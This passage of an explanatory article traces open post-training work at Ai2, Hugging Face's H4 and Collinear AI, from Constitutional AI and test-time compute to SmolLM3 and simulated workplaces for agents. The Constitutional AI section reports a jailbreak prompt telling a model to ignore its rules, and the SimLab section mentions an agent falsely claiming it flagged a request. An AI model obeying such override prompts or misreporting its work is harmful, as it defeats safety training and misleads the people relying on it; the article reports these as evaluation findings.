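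Lambert left a few months later, by 1 June at the latest. His farewell post was online by 2 June and quotes a note he sent to colleagues on his last day, the day before the post went up. He wanted a new start, and wrote that it had been clear since Olmo 3 that changes were coming and that he "never got a big post-training project off the ground after that".

He was gloomier about the field than about Ai2, writing that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further behind. He had watched other labs make rapid gains with newer methods, including training models for long tasks that involve using tools.

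Another open project provides some support for this. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, October 2026) describes the post-training of Snowball, a model from the Marin project, which also publishes its data and code. By the project's own tests, Snowball was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer attributed the lag to immature open software and a severe shortage of good public data for reinforcement learning. His estimate confirms the gap, but a single estimate can't show whether it is growing.

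Lambert said in the farewell post that he would like to fix the problem, though he wasn't sure he would manage it that year. By November he was executive director of Trillium Labs, which he calls his "new post-training non-profit". It looks very small so far, with one team member listed on its Hugging Face page.

Its plans are still fairly general. In June Lambert had said he wanted to train medium-sized open models for specific tasks, where they could be much cheaper than the leading models, and to help open developers coordinate. In his Cornell talk on 20 November, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warned that complete post-training at the frontier was becoming unaffordable for most groups, as pre-training had been in early 2023. He thought a lot of funding and commitment could solve this. Hilf had described much the same obstacle at Ai2, an institute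 with about 200 staff, so it is hard to see how a new nonprofit could overcome it through scale. Cheaper, specialised models seem a more realistic aim.

Under an agreement that Ai2 (2026) announced on 5 August, Hugging Face roughly tripled the institute's storage to nearly two petabytes and lifted the usual limits on download speed. People had downloaded Ai2's models and datasets from the site more than 50 million times since spring 2024. The immediate benefit is hosting, which matters when a release includes training data and many intermediate versions of a model. The two organisations also plan further open-science work together.

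In September Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, had used Ai2's open post-training data and code to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes.

Ai2 also kept using the Tülu name after Lambert left. On 30 November, Lambert's *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) listed open environments for reinforcement learning among the field's most neglected problems. The next day, Ai2 released both a system for generating such environments automatically and a small research agent trained in them (Ai2, *Introducing DR Tulu 2*).

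## H4 and Collinear AI after 2023

Hugging Face kept publishing post-training recipes after Lambert and Rajani left. Tunstall and Beeching, whom TechCrunch counted as H4's two members in November 2023, usually worked with other Hugging Face teams or with outsiders. Tunstall's Hugging Face profile lists shared groups with Argilla, the maths collaboration Project Numina, EPFL in Switzerland and Carnegie Mellon University, but it doesn't show how much work came out of each group.

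### The 2024 releases

H4 first turned to safety, which it had admitted neglecting in Zephyr. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, published on 1 February 2024, adapted a method from Anthropic to open models. A chat model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The rewrite can serve as an SFT example or as the preferred answer in a pair with the original, so nobody has to rate the answers. H4 ran about 42,600 of Anthropic's prompts through Mistral 7B Instruct, using half for SFT and half for preference training. The small model sometimes failed to identify the problem in a bad answer, and H4 found that it needed worked examples to copy.

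The resulting model avoided harmful content on all ten of H4's test prompts, while a model trained without the new data did so on five. When H4 added a well-known jailbreak prompt that orders the model to ignore its rules, the scores fell to five and one. H4 called this strong resistance, which overstates the result because the model failed half the time. Ten prompts are also very few, and H4 itself labelled the test "vibes based". The model didn't become less helpful, at least as measured by MT-Bench.

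H4 kept Zephyr's DPO learning rate for Mistral 7B Constitutional AI, according to the model card. In 2024 it also released Zephyr 7B Gemma, built on Google's Gemma, and again put the training code in the Alignment Handbook. In July, Hugging Face's science team recorded a win in AIMO, a maths competition for AI models.

The team's next big study was also about maths, but involved no training. OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model could solve harder problems if it used more test-time compute, meaning computing power used while answering. Google DeepMind had described ways of doing this but released no code. Beeching, Tunstall and Sasha Rush rebuilt these methods in Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024). Two outside researchers, Charlie Snell and Aviral Kumar, helped by sharing details of their own work.

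They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, between 1 and 256 attempts at each problem in the MATH-500 set. The simplest method was to take the most common answer, but this stopped helping much after about 64 attempts. The next method, best-of-N, picks the solution scored highest by a reward model, which rates each step by how likely it is to lead to the right answer. A weighted version, which did better throughout, adds up the scores of identical answers and picks the answer with the highest total. If three attempts give 12, with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and one gives 15, with a score of 0.9, plain best-of-N picks 15, but the weighted version picks 12 because its scores total 1.1.

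Beam search uses the reward model earlier, on unfinished solutions. With 16 paths, for example, the program might keep the four highest-scoring first steps, write four continuations of each, and score the paths again. Beam search with 16 paths was as accurate as best-of-N with 256 attempts. With 32 paths, the 1B model matched Llama 3.1 8B, at nearly 55% accuracy. On easy problems, beam search often did worse than the simpler methods because one highly scored step could dominate the search. The team's variant avoided this by running several separate searches.

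Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty let Llama 3.2 3B outperform Llama 3.1 70B. The comparison slightly favors the small model because the budgets count its attempts but not the reward model's computation, and because choosing the method requires knowing how hard each problem is. DeepMind had estimated difficulty from 2,048 attempts per problem, eight times H4's largest budget.

### Open R1

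In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, with its weights but without its training data or code. Hugging Face's *Open R1* set out to supply the missing pieces, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method Ai2 had named two months earlier. An outside company, E2B, helped with the project, according to *How Hugging Face Is Using E2B to Replicate DeepSeek-R1*, by E2B employee Tizkova.

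Far more people worked on Open R1 than on Zephyr. The open-source software tracker Ecosyste.ms lists 42 people who changed the code. The project also published training data, including 220,000 maths solutions with the reasoning written out. Its goal was to reproduce R1 fully in the open, though Skila AI's directory entry, *huggingface/open-r1*, already calls it a "fully open reproduction". When Hugging Face's launch post, *Open-R1*, drew a question about this, its author replied that the team was not claiming to have reproduced R1 yet. The project's page still describes it as a work in progress.

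### How Hugging Face post-trained SmolLM3

SmolLM3, released on 8 July 2025, is a three-billion-parameter model that can either answer directly or reason first. Hugging Face published it through its Smol Models group, not H4. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) lists 23 authors, with Tunstall fifth and Beeching seventh. After pre-training and some practice on long documents, the model went through four further stages:

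| Stage | What went in | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mid-training | 35 billion tokens with reasoning traces from R1, used four times | Teach reasoning in general |
| SFT | 1.8 billion tokens from 22 datasets, used four times | Teach both ways of answering |
| Preference training | Ai2's Tülu 3 preference data, plus pairs written by two Qwen3 models | Favour better answers |
| Merging | Several versions of the model itself | Restore its handling of long texts |

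The SFT stage was again short of data, because few public datasets included examples of a model reasoning in everyday conversation or in languages other than English. The team gave existing prompts to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and used the reasoning it generated.

In the third stage, Hugging Face used Ai2's Tülu 3 preference dataset as it stood for direct answers. That dataset had drawn on No Robots, so if Hugging Face used all of it, some of H4's own prompts returned to Hugging Face through Ai2. SmolLM3's pre-training also followed Ai2's OLMo 2 in exempting one part of the model from weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights during training.

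Ai2's data had no pairs for the reasoning mode, so the team cheaply made its own. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer to each prompt, and Qwen3-0.6B, about one-fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected one. The team assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without comparing the two. That assumption must sometimes be wrong, but it is probably right far more often than H4's annotators were in early 2023.

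The training method was anchored preference optimization (APO), a variant of DPO. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so it is the same for log-ratios of +2 and −3 as for −1 and −6. The APO loss differs between these cases because it also depends on how each answer's probability has changed since the start of training. Hugging Face found APO more stable than DPO and better in its internal tests.

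The team did not use a reinforcement learning stage, although Tülu 3 had one. It had learned from Open R1 that reinforcement learning on several kinds of task at once was hard to get right with small models. Working from a fixed set of answers let the team spend its time on the data.

Reasoning mid-training had lowered the model's score on RULER, a test of long texts, and the preference examples were too short to help. The team brought the score back to the base model's level by merging model weights. They averaged the weights of several versions from the preference stage, then combined the result with an earlier version that was good at long texts, using 0.9 of the average and 0.1 of the earlier version.

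Switching on reasoning raised SmolLM3's score on AIME 2025, a maths competition, from 9.3% to 36.7%, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 15.2% to 30.0%. Qwen3 4B, a slightly larger model, still did better on most tests. Hugging Face gave no separate figure for the Tülu 3 data, so the data's contribution is unknown. In October 2025 the company published *The Smol Training Playbook*, a long account of the project that includes the bugs and late-night debugging that papers usually leave out.

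### H4 in 2026

The name H4 was still in use in 2026, but it is unclear whether H4 was still a separate team. In August, its Hugging Face page still had the old motto and featured the Zephyr models and those from the test-time compute study. Tunstall had recently updated the reading list for the company's journal club.

The page's activity feed also includes work by people from other teams. In March it showed the announcement of TRL 1.0, the first version of the training library released with a promise of stability. H4 had modernised the library in 2023 and used it to train Zephyr. Hugging Face reported three million downloads a month and more than 130,000 public models trained with TRL. Judging by those numbers, TRL has mattered more in the long run than any single H4 model.

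### Rajani's lessons from buying data

Rajani's 2023 Stanford CS25 lecture is the fullest account of what H4 got for its half a million dollars, and much of it is discouraging. The team tested Surge AI, Scale AI and Amazon as suppliers of written demonstrations, comparing the lengths of their prompts with OpenAI's. Scale AI's prompts were very short. Amazon's averaged 54 tokens, though one had 1,036. Surge AI's averaged 104 and varied less, so H4 bought its 10,000 demonstrations from Surge AI. The annotators were based in the United States, because OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to prefer US annotators, and some had PhDs.

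In a trial on 300 prompts for the preference data, Scale AI's ratings came closest to the H4 team's own, but this was weak evidence of their quality because the team members agreed so little with one another. H4 asked for more factual questions than in the SFT data because it is easier to judge which of two answers is correct than which of two recipes is better. It also told annotators to put helpfulness ahead of honesty and harmlessness. OpenAI's instructions had the opposite order, but H4's models were so weak that the team wanted to make them useful first.

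The demonstrations were less useful than H4 had hoped. Rajani compared Llama 2 13B trained on them with versions trained on two much smaller datasets, one of which, Meta's LIMA, had only 1,000 examples. The model trained on H4's data scored slightly higher on three of four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but lower than both other versions on MT-Bench, the test closest to what the team was trying to build. Rajani suspected that H4's prompts were too short, but when she varied their length and kept the number of examples fixed, MT-Bench scores changed only slightly, and the shorter prompts did better.

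Adding data beyond about 4,000 examples hardly raised MT-Bench scores either, and they then slipped, so more than half of the purchased data made no detectable difference on this test. Rajani guessed that Zephyr, by contrast, had cost less than $50 to train. That is probably a little low for four hours on 16 high-end chips, and it leaves out what others had spent on the public data, but the purchase still compares badly.

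GPT-4 was also an unreliable judge. When it compared two answers on a scale from 1 to 8, with low numbers favouring the answer on the left, it gave far too many 1s. After Rajani's team told it about this bias, its scores shifted to 5s and 6s, favouring the answer on the right. Randomly swapping the answers' positions spread the bias evenly between the models but didn't remove it. Surprisingly, GPT-4 agreed with people most on creative tasks and least on maths and coding, where there is usually one right answer. Programs are much better suited to checking that kind of work, and Rajani's company later built products around such programs.

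### Collinear's simulated workplaces

Collinear AI started by adapting models to the needs of individual companies, and a jobs-site profile still mentions "customization for enterprise GenAI". By 2026 its main business was building simulated workplaces for AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Companies can test an agent in these simulations before it handles real customers or payroll, and train it on the results.

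Collinear AI's *SimLab* is a program for running these simulations. The user picks a type of workplace, such as a human resources department, and SimLab fills it with records and starts the tools that the agent will use. The agent receives a task and can exchange messages with simulated colleagues while working on it. Another language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, plays the colleagues. When the agent finishes, a program checks the state of the simulated workplace and returns a pass or a fail.

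In one of SimLab's sample tasks, the agent has to flag a biased request to change somebody's pay. A program could check that the salary record is unchanged and that a report has reached the right manager. An agent that only wrote "I have flagged this request" would fail. Such checks apply the idea behind RLVR to office work instead of maths, and a pass can serve as the reward in training. As with RLVR, the program checks only what its author thought to include. Users can add a language model as a second judge, but this brings back some of the problems Rajani had found with GPT-4.

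### The study of impatient users

A simulated colleague who is always patient and clear makes the agent's job too easy. In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), Collinear's researchers and co-author James Zou measured how much this matters. The paper, which lists Rajani last of six authors, introduced TraitBasis, a way to give a simulated user a chosen temperament.

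As a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. TraitBasis finds a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait such as impatience. The simulation then adds some of that direction to the activations of the model playing the user:

h′ = h + a·v

Here h is the original list of numbers, v is the direction for impatience, and a sets its strength. Doubling a should make the user more impatient, and adding a second direction can also make the same user sceptical, all without retraining the model.

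He and colleagues applied this to τ-Bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers. Their version, τ-Trait, covers airlines, shops, telecoms and online healthcare. When the users' behaviour changed, the agents' performance fell by 2–30% on average across leading models. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI companions for family carers, cites the same work for a drop of 18–46%, but the τ-Trait paper's abstract gives 2–30%. The τ-Trait paper first appeared in October 2025 and was presented as a talk in 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

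*InvisibleBench* also makes a fair objection to adding impatience as a standalone trait. A carer who snaps at a chatbot after 18 months may be worn out by caring rather than impatient by nature, and is likely to need a different response. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) suggests another difference between simulated and real people. It compared 2,000 simulated conversations with a study of human participants, using the same AI agents in both. The simulations captured personality types fairly well but seemed to miss how strongly people react to the AI's own traits, such as how open it is about its reasoning. The study did not test TraitBasis, but the problem could easily affect any product that replaces users with language models.

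### What Collinear claims and what it shares

Collinear's commercial claims rest on much thinner evidence than its research. AWS's *Collinear streamlines model customization using Amazon SageMaker AI*, a customer story that promotes Amazon's cloud service, credits the company's simulations with "roughly 90 percent real-world fidelity" but doesn't explain how this was measured. It also reports that Collinear cut its experiments from two or three weeks to between two and five days, a reduction of up to 90%. That is the best case, from three weeks to two days, while going from two weeks to five days would be a reduction of about 64%.

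According to the same story, Collinear works with Amazon itself and with three of the world's top four AI labs, which are unnamed. Another jobs-site profile lists ServiceNow, IBM, HUMAIN and Zoho as customers. None of this shows what the customers bought or whether their agents improved.

Collinear shares part of its work. τ-Trait, by He and colleagues, is available for anyone to use. The company has also published a code repository for *Collinear TraitMix Simulations*, its product based on TraitBasis, which can produce training data as well as tests. SimLab's code has a permissive open-source licence, but unlike H4's recipes, it requires a key from Collinear, even when users run it on their own computers. It also generates new tasks through the company's servers. The first version of the package on Collinear's download page is about 125 kilobytes, far too small to contain a language model.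 SimLab fills only part of the gap in open training environments that Lambert pointed to in November 2026.
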